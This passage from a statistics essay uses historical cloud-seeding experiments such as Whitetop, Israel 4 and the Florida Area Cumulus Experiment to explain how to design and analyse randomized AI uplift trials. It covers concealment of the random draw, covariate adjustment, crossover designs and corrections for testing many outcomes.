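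This split alone could be another accident of subdividing the data. The group also checked the ten hours before seeding was due to start and found that much of the rain was already missing on E-days, including in areas far upwind. Silver iodide can't reduce rain that falls before its release, so the groups of days must have differed from the start, either through bad luck or because something other than chance had influenced the draw. The Berkeley statisticians wrote that random selection could "hardly" have produced such differences, and urged "extreme caution" about any conclusion from Whitetop, for or against seeding.

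Their suspicion had some practical basis. The project left the envelopes containing the decisions with its field staff, and the pilots could hear radio forecasts of big storms approaching. Someone who preferred not to fly into a storm had a motive to interfere and perhaps an opportunity. But this evidence was circumstantial, and Neyman granted that the draw might have been faultless.

Braham rejected the charge because he had been personally involved and knew how carefully his group had set up the draw. He also objected that the Berkeley group had defined E-days after the experiment, and that the three rainfall statistics they tested were not independent. Dawkins and Scott replied that they had never searched for the days with the worst results and had taken the definition of E-days from Braham's own wind rule.

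Both objections deserve some weight. Anyone who checks enough characteristics of a random draw will find one that looks suspicious. With 12 independent checks at the 5% level, a fair draw fails at least one 46% of the time. But rain just before seeding was an obvious thing to check, because it is a good predictor of rain later the same day. Tampering and bad luck would produce the same rainfall measurements, so further analysis of the rainfall could not settle which had happened.

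The reason seeded E-days began drier hardly matters for estimating the effect of seeding. If they began drier for any reason, they would probably have stayed drier even without seeding, so nobody can attribute the afternoon's shortfall to silver iodide. Braham thought the overall shortfall was probably due to chance. But he complained that many people took the accusation as sufficient reason to disregard everything Whitetop had found about decreases in rain.

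### How to protect the draw

Braham could offer only his word that the draw was sound. A few precautions, most of them cheap, would have given him something better.

The most important precaution is to keep each assignment hidden until the unit is irrevocably in the experiment. Schulz (1995), writing about medical trials, points out that researchers often generate a random sequence carefully and then neglect to conceal it. If the person admitting patients can find out that the next one will get the new treatment, he can turn away a patient who looks too ill, and the random sequence will no longer keep the comparison fair. At Whitetop, an outsider could have held the sequence. The staff would have telephoned each morning to register the day as eligible and give the position of the seeding line, and only then heard the assignment. The Berkeley group could have answered its question from the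 outsider's log. The staff's departures from the selection rules also would not have biased the comparison, because the staff would not have known which group a doubtful day would join.

Blocking makes chance differences between the groups less likely. Whitetop used an unrestricted draw, in effect a separate coin toss for each day. The staff could instead have blocked by sorting eligible days by the morning's forecast and seeding a random half of the days in each category. *Randomization choices*, a chapter in an online guide to trials of public policies, accepts coin tosses as valid but recommends drawing a fixed number of units where possible, because coin tosses can produce unequal groups and so reduce statistical power. With ten people, coin tosses produce two groups of five about a quarter of the time, and a split of 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time.

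Blocking makes concealment more important. If staff know that two of every four stormy days get seeded, and two of the first three were seeded, they know the fourth won't be. Researchers can make assignments harder to predict by varying the block sizes and keeping them secret.

Blinded scoring protects the measurements, as Decker's work did at Whitetop. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps the groups comparable after the draw by analyzing every unit in the group to which chance assigned it, whatever happened afterwards. Neyman quotes Braham's final report on days that met the criteria but on which the seeding aircraft could not take off. If the staff had dropped such days after drawing "seed", they would have removed some of the stormiest weather from the seeded group while leaving similar days in the unseeded one. By Braham's account the draw came last, so cancellations before it would have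 affected both groups equally. If the aircraft fails to take off after a "seed" draw, the safe course is still to count the day as seeded. This dilutes the estimated effect but doesn't bias the comparison toward finding one.

### A randomization test on ten people

Random assignment also provides a test that needs no assumptions about how rainfall or skill varies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that is small enough to show every step of the test. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the internet arm finished.

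The test first assumes that the model made no difference to anyone. In that case the same four people would have finished whichever arm they were in, and the random draw alone determined how many of them were given the model. There are 252 equally likely ways to divide ten people into two arms of five.

| Finishers who land in the AI arm | Possible draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.4% |
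| 1 | 60 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 120 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 60 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.4% |

Three or more finishers land in the AI arm in 66 of the 252 draws, so the one-sided p-value is 0.26. With four finishers in total, only a result of four to none would have been significant.

Larger studies have too many possible draws to list, so a computer takes a random sample of them. *Analysis choices*, from the same guide, explains that researchers reassign the treatment many times, recalculate the effect each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the one the study observed. Each imaginary draw has to follow the procedure that the researchers used. If the Los Alamos researchers had first matched the volunteers in five pairs and tossed a coin within each pair, there would have been 32 possible draws instead of 252. The method works as well for inches of rain as for counts of successes. A few enormous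 storms don't invalidate it, but they can make it less able to detect a real effect.

The table also shows how often arms of five are badly unbalanced. Suppose that four of the ten Los Alamos volunteers are naturally good at careful manual work. In 132 of the 252 draws, or 52% of the time, one arm will get at least three of the four and would begin the study noticeably more able than the other.

The next table extends this to any normally distributed skill, measured in standard deviations (SD). On a typical IQ test, half an SD is 7.5 points.

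| People per arm | Chance that the arms differ by more than ¼ SD | Chance that they differ by more than ½ SD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 43% |
| 10 | 58% | 26% |
| 20 | 43% | 11% |
| 77 | 12% | 0.2% |

These imbalances don't make a small trial invalid, because the p-value and confidence interval already account for them. But the result of one small trial may depend more on who was in each arm than on the model.

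The pilot had other features that make its counts hard to interpret. When volunteers in either arm said they were stuck, an expert offered help, such as writing another prompt. This let the researchers see how people handled later stages, which is a sensible aim for a pilot, but the internet arm probably did better than it would have without the help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns against taking that arm's success as ground truth. Volunteers who failed could also try again. The paper gives the final total for the internet arm as three of five, but its counts for first and second attempts add up to two. In an arm of five, that difference changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

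### Keeping AI out of the internet arm

People in the internet arm may get help from AI anyway, or become discouraged when they learn that others have a model. Whitetop may have had a problem like the first, with silver iodide drifting into the control area.

Active Site took more precautions against this than most. Hong and colleagues report that it enrolled all 153 people before randomizing them in a single batch, so nobody could decide whether to admit someone based on which assignment came next. Participants worked only during study hours, on laptops that the researchers provided. The researchers blocked AI models for the internet arm on both the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them.

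In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to using AI in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If that is accurate, they used AI in at most about 1.3% of the arm's sessions, which is far too little to hide a large effect, though people may underreport breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four didn't change any conclusion. Excluding them is a reasonable check, but it shouldn't replace the main analysis, because people who seek forbidden help may be unusually determined.

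Heavier contamination would make a real effect much harder to detect. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but 30% of the internet arm secretly uses it throughout. The internet arm's success rate would rise to 26%, and the difference between the arms would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14. Researchers would then need more than twice as many people to detect it.

Blocking AI this thoroughly also makes the control arm less realistic, because fewer and fewer people search the internet without AI. The comparison gives a clean estimate of uplift over an internet without AI, which may not be what a would-be attacker would otherwise use. If a company wants to know what its new model adds to the models already available, the control arm should be allowed to use those older models. Researchers then need to specify which ones and record their use, rather than rely on participants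 breaking the rules to use them.

Active Site could hide from its assessors which arm each participant was in, but participants know whether they have a model. Between week 2 and week 8, people in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it did. Such beliefs can change how hard people try. But Hong and colleagues gave both arms a standard workload questionnaire, and participants in the two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that the internet arm gave up.

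The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. Twelve were from the internet arm and 13 from the AI arm, which is some reassurance that access to a model didn't affect who stayed. People could still have left the two arms for different reasons, for example if bored people left one and struggling people left the other.

The arms also looked well balanced on education, field and experience at the start. However, Hong and colleagues collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after people had begun working with or without a model. The delay wouldn't change someone's field of study, but it could affect how they rate their own experience in biology. Surveying people before random assignment would have avoided this doubt.

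### Models that change during the trial

Whitetop changed its treatment partway through. Seeding began at 11 a.m. in the first two summers and at 10 a.m. in the last three. Braham later asked statisticians when it was legitimate to combine data from before and after a change like this, or even one as small as a new supplier of silver iodide. He also asked whether the answer could ever be more than a subjective judgment.

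The changes are larger and faster for AI models. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in 2026 described rapidly changing systems and control groups that are hard to isolate as basic difficulties for uplift studies.

Random assignment can keep the comparison fair when the AI model is updated during a study, if researchers draw both arms at the same time. If they recruit people in waves, they should randomize within each wave and compare the AI arm with the internet arm of the same wave. Otherwise, a wave with a better model might also have more capable recruits, as with the seeded storms that came from a favorable direction. Active Site's study avoided this problem because it had a single batch of participants, so any change to the model during the eight weeks would have reached the whole AI arm at once.

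A fair comparison can still give a meaningless combined result. Suppose a study has two equal waves, and 20% of participants in the internet arm succeed in each. In the AI arm, 24% succeed with the old model and 36% with the new one. The pooled uplift is 10 percentage points, which matches neither the old model's 4 nor the new model's 16. Reporting the waves separately gives the right uplift for each model, but each estimate uses only half the sample.

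Researchers can avoid mixing model versions by fixing one for the whole trial, if the company agrees to keep it running. The result may be out of date when they publish it, but it will at least apply to a model they can name. If they can't fix the version, they should log which one each participant used and when. Researchers can use the logs to describe the treatment, but the logs are a poor basis for comparing versions within the AI arm, because participants who choose their own model aren't randomly assigned to it.

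## Using covariates to remove noise

Random assignment makes a comparison fair on average, but one group can still get wetter days or more skilled people by luck. Researchers can correct for part of that luck using a covariate, which is a measurement that predicts the outcome and that the treatment cannot change.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, explains the idea with a 1937 study in which a researcher wanted to estimate the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area takes time, so he measured only a small sample, but he weighed every leaf. If the sampled leaves were lighter than average, their area was probably below average too, so he could raise his estimate. In a trial, each arm is a random sample of everyone who took part. If the AI arm did worse than the whole group on a test before the trial, researchers can raise that arm's average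 result in the trial in the same way.

The benefit depends on r, the correlation between the covariate and the outcome. A straight-line prediction from the covariate explains a share r² of the variance in the outcome and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. The sample size a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so n people with the covariate give about the same precision as n/(1 − r²) without it.

| Correlation with the outcome | Variance left | 100 people are worth about |
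|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.65 | 58% | 173 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.85 | 28% | 360 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

A covariate that only weakly predicts the outcome is hardly worth collecting. Adjusting for one that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome improves precision about as much as doubling the sample, and the gains grow quickly at higher correlations.

### Control areas and the double ratio

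The usual covariate in cloud seeding has been rain in an unseeded area near the target, since a day that is wet in one place is usually wet in the other. *A survey and assessment of the design and evaluation techniques* (Sharma, 1981) describes the difficulty of choosing this control area. It has to be close enough for its rain to track the target's, but seeding is more likely to affect a closer area.

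The standard way to use the control area is the double ratio:

DR = (R_s / R_u) / (C_s / C_u).

R_s and R_u are the target's average rainfall on seeded and unseeded days, and C_s and C_u are the same averages for the covariate. If the seeded days happened to be 10% wetter everywhere, R_s/R_u and C_s/C_u both rise by 10%, and the chance difference cancels out. *On the distribution of statistics suitable for evaluating rainfall stimulation experiments* (Gabriel and Feder, 1967) studies how such statistics behave, and papers on later seeding experiments cite the version published in 1969.

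Contamination of the control area biases the double ratio. If seeding adds 15% to the target's rain and 5% to the control area's, the double ratio is 1.15/1.05, or about 1.10, which understates the effect by about a third. If seeding instead reduces the control area's rain by 5%, the ratio is about 1.21, which overstates the effect.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, the Berkeley statisticians who re-analyzed Whitetop, developed tests that could use weather measurements as predictors. *Note on Project SCUD* (Wells and Wells, 1967) works through an example. Project SCUD was a New York University experiment on storms forming along the east coast of the United States. Over two winters, Navy personnel seeded 19 storms and left 18 unseeded. The seeded storms brought an average of 0.322 inches of rain to the coastal region, 6% more than the 0.305 inches from the unseeded storms.

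But the seeded storms also had far more water vapor flowing into the region. The test allows for this by first predicting each storm's rain, ŷ, from a regression fitted to all 37 storms as if seeding did nothing. It then compares how far the actual rain, y, departed from the prediction in the two groups:

Z = [Σ_seeded (y − ŷ)ŷ − Σ_unseeded (y − ŷ)ŷ] / [S √(Σ ŷ²)].

S is the typical size of the prediction errors, and the sum under the root covers all the storms. If seeding multiplies rain by a fixed factor, it adds or removes the most water in the wettest storms, so each error counts in proportion to the predicted rain.

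Two predictors, the inflow of water vapor and an index of north–south air circulation, cut the unexplained variance in rainfall from 0.043 to 0.017. With them, the 37 storms gave as precise an estimate as more than 90 storms would have given without them. A third predictor, the storm's latitude, was correlated with rainfall (−0.43) but added nothing once the other two were in the regression, because it largely duplicated them. With all three predictors, Wells and Wells estimated that seeding had reduced rain by 20%, whereas the estimate without covariates was a small increase. The formula gives a Z of about −1.7 with the two useful predictors, which is not significant in a two-sided test.

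According to Sharma, Neyman and Scott found that three well-chosen predictors could reduce the number of storms or days an experiment needed by nearly a factor of four. This implies that the predictors explained about three-quarters of the variance.

### Israel 4

Israel had been seeding clouds in its north for 38 years when its Water Authority decided to test the practice again. Two randomized experiments in the 1960s and 1970s had supported seeding, but later studies had raised doubts, and desalination plants now offered another source of water. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) describes the new trial, which ran from December 2013 to spring 2020 in the hills around Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee).

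The target area had 36 planned rain gauges. A day entered the experiment if it met conditions on wind, cloud temperature and radar echoes, and if at least 2 mm of rain was forecast. The staff opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to seed only after the day had qualified. The statisticians had balanced the envelopes in blocks, with seven of every 14 single-day envelopes marked for seeding, but had not told the staff about the blocks. On seeded days an aircraft and 16 ground generators released silver iodide. When suitable weather arrived late in a day, the staff combined that day with the next into one 48-hour unit.

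Simulations with past rainfall suggested that about 300 units would give 80% power to detect a 20% gain. The committee running the trial expected 35 to 40 units a year and planned for eight years, with a formal look at the results after four. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive. To keep the total risk at 5%, the committee required a p-value below 0.001 at the first look and below 0.049 at the end.

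After four years, the double ratio was slightly below 1, so the trial continued. By seven years, it had 206 units, 103 seeded and 103 unseeded.

| Average per unit | Seeded | Unseeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the target area | 15.77 mm | 13.27 mm | 1.19 |
| Forecast rain in the target area | 11.90 mm | 10.21 mm | 1.17 |

Rainfall was 19% higher in the seeded units than in the unseeded ones, almost exactly the gain the planners had hoped to detect. But the forecasts, from a weather model that did not include seeding, were also 17% higher for the seeded units, so those units had wetter weather regardless of seeding. Dividing one ratio by the other gives 1.02, and Benjamini and colleagues report 1.018 from the unrounded data, a gain of 1.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −11% to +16%, and the one-sided p-value is 0.40.

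The forecasts were too low, but this didn't bias the result. Actual rain was about 1.33 times the forecast on seeded units and 1.30 times on unseeded ones. The double ratio is the first number divided by the second, so any error that affects both groups equally cancels out.

The planners of Israel 4 first intended to use coastal rain as the control, as earlier Israeli experiments had, but switched to forecasts after finding that they predicted the target's rain better. During the experiment, the correlation with rain in the target area was 0.85 for the forecast and 0.65 for coastal rain. The forecast left 28% of the variance unexplained and coastal rain would have left 58%, so the forecast needed about half as many units for the same precision. At the pace of Israel 4, matching its precision would have taken about 15 years with coastal rain and 25 years with no covariate. Using a forecast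 also avoids the risk of silver iodide contaminating a control area close to the target.

Without a covariate, the confidence interval for the 19% gain would have run from roughly −8% to +54%. That result isn't significant either, but supporters of seeding could reasonably have found it encouraging.

The committee stopped the trial a year early because an eighth year was very unlikely to change the result. For the final result to be significant, the double ratio over all eight years had to reach about 1.11, which would have required roughly a doubling of rain in the last year alone. Benjamini and colleagues calculated that even if seeding increased rain by 25%, the chance of such a year was about 0.3%. Stopping after a small effect introduces very little bias, unlike stopping because of a large early effect, which tends to exaggerate it.

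The standard error of 0.07 implies that Israel 4 ended with about 83% power for a 20% gain, slightly more than its planners had wanted from 300 units. The result is therefore good evidence against a 20% gain but weak evidence against a 10% gain, which a trial this precise would miss about 60% of the time. The Water Authority ended the seeding program along with the experiment after weighing the cost of seeding against the value of the extra rain it could expect, which didn't require proof that the effect was zero. The result applies only to seeding as Israel practiced it. The trial left out days with little forecast rain because seeding them wouldn't have paid, but recent physical studies suggest that seeding works best in clouds that are inefficient at producing rain naturally.

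### What predicts success in an uplift study

Nobody can predict people's outcomes as well as a weather model predicts rain. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only when the outcome was a standardized test score or medical costs and the covariates included an earlier measurement of the same thing. Explaining 30% of the variance improves precision as much as adding about 43% more people. In Lin's own example, a trial of payments for good grades at a Canadian university, adjusting for men's high-school grades reduced the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points, about as much as adding 17% more students would.

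The best covariate in an uplift study is therefore the score on a pretest that closely resembles the main task. Everyone takes the pretest without AI, before random assignment. For a planning exercise, participants could write a short plan on a different harmless subject, and the same experts could score it. For laboratory work, a supervised session of basic handling might predict performance better than a questionnaire. General reasoning scores and years of study are easier to collect but will usually predict performance less well. However, a pretest takes up participants' time and gives novices practice, which makes them slightly more experienced.

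*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording both baseline skill and AI literacy, meaning how well someone can already use AI models. AI literacy is an unusual covariate that complicates the analysis, because it may matter a great deal in the AI arm and hardly at all in the internet arm.

Researchers could also imitate the Israeli forecast by using data from the internet arms of earlier trials to build a formula that predicts a novice's score from all the baseline measurements. Each person's predicted score would then be the only covariate in the new trial. Because the formula comes from outside the trial, nobody can tune it to the new results. Few groups have yet released enough participant-level data to make this practical.

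The gain is much smaller when the outcome is success or failure and success is rare. Suppose 6.6% of people complete a task without AI, as in the internet arm of the Active Site trial, and a pretest picks out a quarter of the participants who have a 20% chance of success, while the others have about 2%. Even this excellent pretest would explain only about 10% of the variance, so adjusting for it would make a trial of 153 people about as precise as an unadjusted trial of 170. Four in five of the people it picks out would still fail, and the pretest can't show which ones. If half of all participants succeeded, a pretest that split them into equal groups with 80% and 20% chances of success would explain 36% of the variance.

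### Freedman's warning and Lin's reply

The usual way to adjust for a covariate in a trial with people is a regression:

score = a + b × (1 if in the AI arm, otherwise 0) + c × covariate.

The number b is the estimated uplift after adjusting for differences in the covariate. The slope c is the same for everyone, so one extra point on the pretest changes the predicted outcome by the same amount with AI as without.

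Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, objected that random assignment doesn't justify these assumptions. He used a model in which each person has a fixed outcome under each treatment and only the assignment is random. He showed that under this model, adjustment can reduce precision as well as improve it, the usual standard errors can be wrong, and adjusted estimates are somewhat biased in small samples. In one of his examples with three treatments and n people, the true variance of a comparison between two treatments is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n or 5/n, depending on how much outcomes vary in the third group. In an uplift trial with two models and an internet arm, the spread of scores under one model could therefore distort the reported uncertainty about the other.

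Lin accepted Freedman's mathematics but showed that in large samples the problems are minor or easy to fix. Fitting a separate line in each arm, so that the slope can differ with and without AI, can't reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. A different formula, called the sandwich estimator, corrects the standard errors. The bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

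Lin's arithmetic shows where the ordinary regression fails. Suppose each point of AI literacy adds 10 to the score in the AI arm but only 2 in the internet arm, and the AI arm's average literacy is one point below the average for the whole trial. If the arms are equal in size, the internet arm's average is then one point above. The right correction adds 10 to the AI arm's score and subtracts 2 from the internet arm's, which raises the estimated uplift by 12. The ordinary regression uses a single slope for both arms, about 6 here, so it adds 6 to the AI arm's score and subtracts 6 from the internet arm's. Both corrections are wrong, but together they also raise the estimate by 12.

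If the AI arm is nine times as large, the internet arm must be nine points above the average, and the right correction is 10 + 18 = 28. The single slope is about 9.2, close to the larger arm's slope, and gives a correction of 9.2 + 82.8 = 92.

Researchers with two equal arms can therefore use either method. With unequal arms, or several models in one trial, they should fit separate lines. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats Lin's method as resolving Freedman's critique and as one case of a wider family that also allows curved relationships. These methods all assume that each arm has many more people than covariates, so a pilot with five people per arm is too small for them.

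Trials that report odds ratios have a further problem, because an adjusted odds ratio can exceed an unadjusted one even when the arms are perfectly balanced. Suppose half the participants have a 10% chance of success without AI and 25% with it, and the other half have 50% and 75%. The odds ratio is 3 in each half. Overall, success rises from 30% to 50%, and the odds ratio is 2.3. Both figures are correct. Differences in success rates don't have this problem. In this example, the average of the 15-point and 25-point increases equals the overall increase of 20 points.

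### Giving each person both treatments

The closest match for a person is the same person on another task. In a crossover trial, each participant does one task with AI and another without it, in random order. Cloud seeders used the same idea with two areas. On each day, chance decided which area they seeded, and the other served as the control. They combined the two areas, A and B, in the root double ratio:

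RDR = √[(A_s / A_u) × (B_s / B_u)].

Every day provides both a seeded and an unseeded measurement, so data accumulate twice as fast as with a fixed target and control, as Sharma notes. The first Israeli experiment used this design.

The saving can be even larger with people. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover with 40 people is as precise as a trial with 200 people in separate arms, or 128 if they also take a pretest.

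The main hazard is carry-over. A person who uses a model for the first task may remember what they learned from it when they do the second task without it. In medicine, researchers can often avoid this by waiting for a drug to leave the body, but in an uplift study they can't wait for people to forget what they learned.

Suppose people score 50 on their first task without AI, everyone gains 5 points from practice by the second task, and AI adds 10. Suppose also that people who start with AI keep 6 of those 10 points afterwards.

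| Order | First task | Second task | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| Internet first | 50 | 65 | 15 |

The average of the last column is 7, although the true uplift is 10, because carry-over lowers only the first difference. Ordinary practice doesn't change the average, because it lowers one difference by 5 and raises the other by 5. Carry-over can also make the uplift look too large, if people who let the model do the work learn less than they would have by searching for themselves and so do worse on the second task.

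Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the total scores of the two orders, here 121 and 115. But this compares different people, so it includes all the noise the crossover was meant to remove, and a trial of 40 will usually miss a difference of 6. Making the two tasks less alike reduces carry-over, but it also lowers the correlation that makes the design efficient. Cloud seeders faced the same trade-off when choosing the distance between two areas. The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment used a less efficient design with a single area because its researchers feared that seeding one area would disturb the clouds in the other.

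The pretest design is safer. Everyone does the first task without AI, and a randomly chosen group gets a model for the second. In the example above, this needs about three times as many people as a perfect crossover, but nobody can carry anything over from a model they haven't used. Crossovers make most sense for short computer tasks that draw on separate knowledge. In an eight-week laboratory trial, a second period would double the length, and people would certainly retain what they learned about handling cells.

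### Choosing covariates before the results

A covariate measured after people get access to AI can remove the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose a model raises scores by 10 points entirely by teaching people facts, and researchers adjust for a quiz that participants took after a week of using it. The estimated uplift will be near zero because the quiz score will account for the gain. Active Site's late baseline surveys would therefore be risky covariates wherever access to AI could have changed the answers. Sharma writes that cloud seeding must not affect the predictor. Yet one of the predictors he lists as having been used is the maximum height of radar echoes, which some kinds of seeding aim to increase. It is a valid covariate only if researchers measure it before seeding.

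Researchers also need to choose their covariates before they see the results. Ten candidates allow 1,024 combinations, and someone who tries many of them can pick the one that gives the answer they like best. In Project SCUD, estimates from the same 37 storms varied widely with the method of analysis. The raw averages suggest that seeding increased rainfall by 6%, the original analysis of the logarithms of rainfall estimated a 6% loss, and Wells and Wells estimated a 20% loss.

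Even Israel 4 did not fully avoid this problem. The committee began with one forecast model and later switched to another, which it ran retroactively for every day since the start. It preferred the second model because the forecasts correlated more strongly with rain on the experiment's own unseeded days. This criterion is sensible and doesn't directly favor any particular seeding effect, but the committee was reviewing the results every year. Using rainfall from before 2013 to choose the model would have prevented any suspicion. The data and code are public, so others can check how much the choice matters.

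*Nudging a Pseudo-Science Towards a Science* (Chambers, Beare and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Oman of a method that sends electrically charged particles up from the ground. Most specialists consider the method too weak to affect rain. The researchers modeled rainfall at each gauge on each day, with covariates for terrain and weather, instead of averaging over a whole area. The analysis they specified before the trial gave a gain of 16.23%, and a more elaborate one designed afterwards gave 17.64%. The similarity suggests that later modeling choices didn't create the result. However, both analyses cover only gauges that recorded some rain. If the treatment affected whether a gauge got any rain, the treated and untreated readings may not be comparable, and covariates wouldn't reliably fix that. One of the researchers works for Australian Rain Technologies.

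Uplift researchers can choose covariates from a pilot, or from the trial's own data with the arm assignments hidden. They should write down the covariates, any transformations, and how they will handle missing answers. Lin agrees with Freedman that the unadjusted result should come first, because readers can see that nobody searched through models to find it. In Israel 4, that would have meant printing the 19% beside the 1.8% and using the forecasts to explain the difference.

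## Testing many outcomes and subgroups

Researchers have as much room to search for a favorable answer when they choose outcomes, areas, time periods and types of weather as when they choose covariates. If a treatment does nothing and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

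Real outcomes are rarely independent. A day that is wet at one gauge, for example, is usually wet at the next. False positives therefore come in clusters, which tends to lower the chance of getting at least one, but the average number stays at one per 20 tests.

The number of tests in a published paper can also understate the multiplicity problem. Suppose a researcher looks at a table of rainfall, notices that seeded days were wetter when the wind came from the west, and tests only that. He has run one test, but he would have tested any other wind direction that had looked promising. In the 1979 discussion of Project Whitetop, a statistician argued that reasonable analyses add to multiplicity even when researchers skip them because the data look discouraging.

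### The Florida experiment's first phase

After the single-cloud experiments of 1968 and 1970, the Florida Area Cumulus Experiment (FACE) tested whether seeding many clouds would increase rain over a fixed area of 13,000 square kilometers. Aircraft dropped silver iodide flares into the tops of growing clouds to make the water in them freeze. Freezing water gives off heat, which the researchers expected to make the clouds grow larger and rain more. On control days, the crews dropped placebo flares instead. The first phase, FACE-1, ran for five summers between 1970 and 1976, according to *FACE-1* (1982), a government account of its design and data.

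By the end of 1975 the researchers had 48 randomized days. Woodley, Simpson and colleagues (1977), in *Rainfall Results, 1970-1975*, reported that a simple comparison of these days gave no evidence that seeding had appreciably changed rainfall in the target area. They then divided the days by whether showers moved across the peninsula or developed in place, and adjusted for natural rainfall with a stepwise regression, which adds or drops predictors according to how much they improve the fit. After both steps, they reported "persuasive evidence" of an effect.

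On days with moving showers, rain increased significantly both in the target area and in the "floating target" (the treated clouds). On the other days, more tentative evidence suggested that the treated clouds produced more rain, but the total over the target area did not change.

Woodley and colleagues had physical reasons for dividing the days this way, but they still had many analyses to choose from. Two definitions of the target and three sets of days (all, moving and stationary) make six comparisons. Each comparison can be run with any of the 32 combinations of five predictors, for a total of 192 analyses. These overlap too much for anyone to work out the false-positive rate from that number. But an ordinary p-value is valid only if researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, which isn't true of a search like this one.

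The result also depended on very few days. Joanne Simpson, commenting on Braham's 1979 article, wrote that six or seven "blockbuster" seeded days with very heavy rain accounted for most of the difference. A colleague's equations suggested that those days would have been quite dry without seeding, but he had developed the equations while exploring the FACE-1 data. Nickerson (1979), in *FACE Rainfall Results*, questioned whether the experiment had found an effect of seeding or only natural variability.

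### A second phase fixed in advance

Several contributors to the 1979 discussion thought cloud seeders had confused exploratory experiments with confirmatory ones. In an exploratory experiment, researchers may search for effects and change the design as they learn, provided they report everything they tried. In a confirmatory experiment, they state beforehand what they want to confirm and how, and then change nothing. Simpson thought people had treated Whitetop as confirmatory when it should have been exploratory. The statistician John Tukey set out the distinction in 1969, although participants at a 1959 conference on weather modification had already discussed it. Braham hoped for more confirmatory experiments, and gave the second phase of FACE as an example.

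The plan for that phase, *The FACE confirmatory program (FACE-2)* (1978), fixed the periods of treatment and measurement and required between 35 and 60 days on which crews dropped at least 60 flares. Nobody would reveal which days had real silver iodide until the fieldwork and rainfall measurements were complete. The plan also set specific criteria for confirmation. However, Simpson conceded in 1979 that meteorologists and statisticians had failed to agree on objective rules for dealing with unsuitable clouds, even though the second phase had already begun.

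The FACE-2 researchers hoped to get all the days they needed in the summer of 1978, but after two summers they had only 31, according to *1979 Florida Area Cumulus Experiment (FACE)*. They finished in 1980 with 51. They published every day's rainfall and covariates in *FACE-2 data reductions and analyses (prior to disclosure of the treatment decisions)* (1981) before learning which days had been seeded, so nobody could suspect them of adjusting the measurements to fit the result.

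FACE-1 had suggested that seeding might increase rain in the target by as much as 40%, but FACE-2 did not confirm an increase. The experimenters then repeated most of their earlier analyses on the new data, including covariate analyses that the confirmatory plan had excluded. Rainfall was higher on seeded days, but the differences were small and not significant. They later fitted a new model of Florida rainfall to both phases and estimated gains of 30% to 45% in the first and 10% to 15% in the second. Only the first-phase result was significant at the 5% level. They considered the question of whether the two phases had really given different results unresolved.

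They had a point, because an experiment with only 51 days could easily miss a gain of 10% to 15%. Israel 4 had four times as many units and a very good covariate, and it would still have missed a 10% gain more often than not. FACE-2 therefore did not show that seeding had no effect. But we should also expect a smaller second estimate when researchers follow up a result because it looked large. The experimenters also chose the new model after seeing the results of both phases, so its estimate for FACE-2 is again exploratory.

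The experimenters were more careful when they planned to look for effects on rain outside the target area. *FACE-2 Data Reductions and Analyses (Prior to Disclosure of the Treatment Decisions)* (Meitín, Woodley and Griffith, 1981) divides the surroundings into eight directions and five distances, and measures direction both by the compass and relative to the wind. That makes 80 comparisons even before dividing the day into half-hours, and about four would be significant by chance. Meitín and colleagues called the work exploratory before they knew the treatments, and wrote that it could not confirm any result of FACE-1.

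Uplift researchers can't easily copy the two phases, because the model they explored may be obsolete by the time they confirm anything. They could instead recruit everyone at once, explore the results from a random half of the participants, and use the other half to test the most promising outcome. But this test would have much less power. If the full sample has 80% power for a single one-sided test, half of it has about 54%, and that assumes the researchers picked the right outcome from the exploratory half.

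### Ways to correct for many tests

The simplest solution is to name one primary endpoint, as the planners of Israel 4 did with their double ratio. Researchers who want to test several outcomes can use one of four common corrections.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five outcomes, each needs a p-value of 0.01 or less to count as significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or below, however the outcomes are related.

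**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but is less strict. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With five outcomes, they compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

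**Ordered testing** requires researchers to rank the outcomes before the study. They test each outcome in turn at the full 5% significance level and stop at the first one that isn't significant. The threshold stays at 5% however many outcomes there are, but researchers can't claim even a strong result as significant if they ranked it below an outcome that failed.

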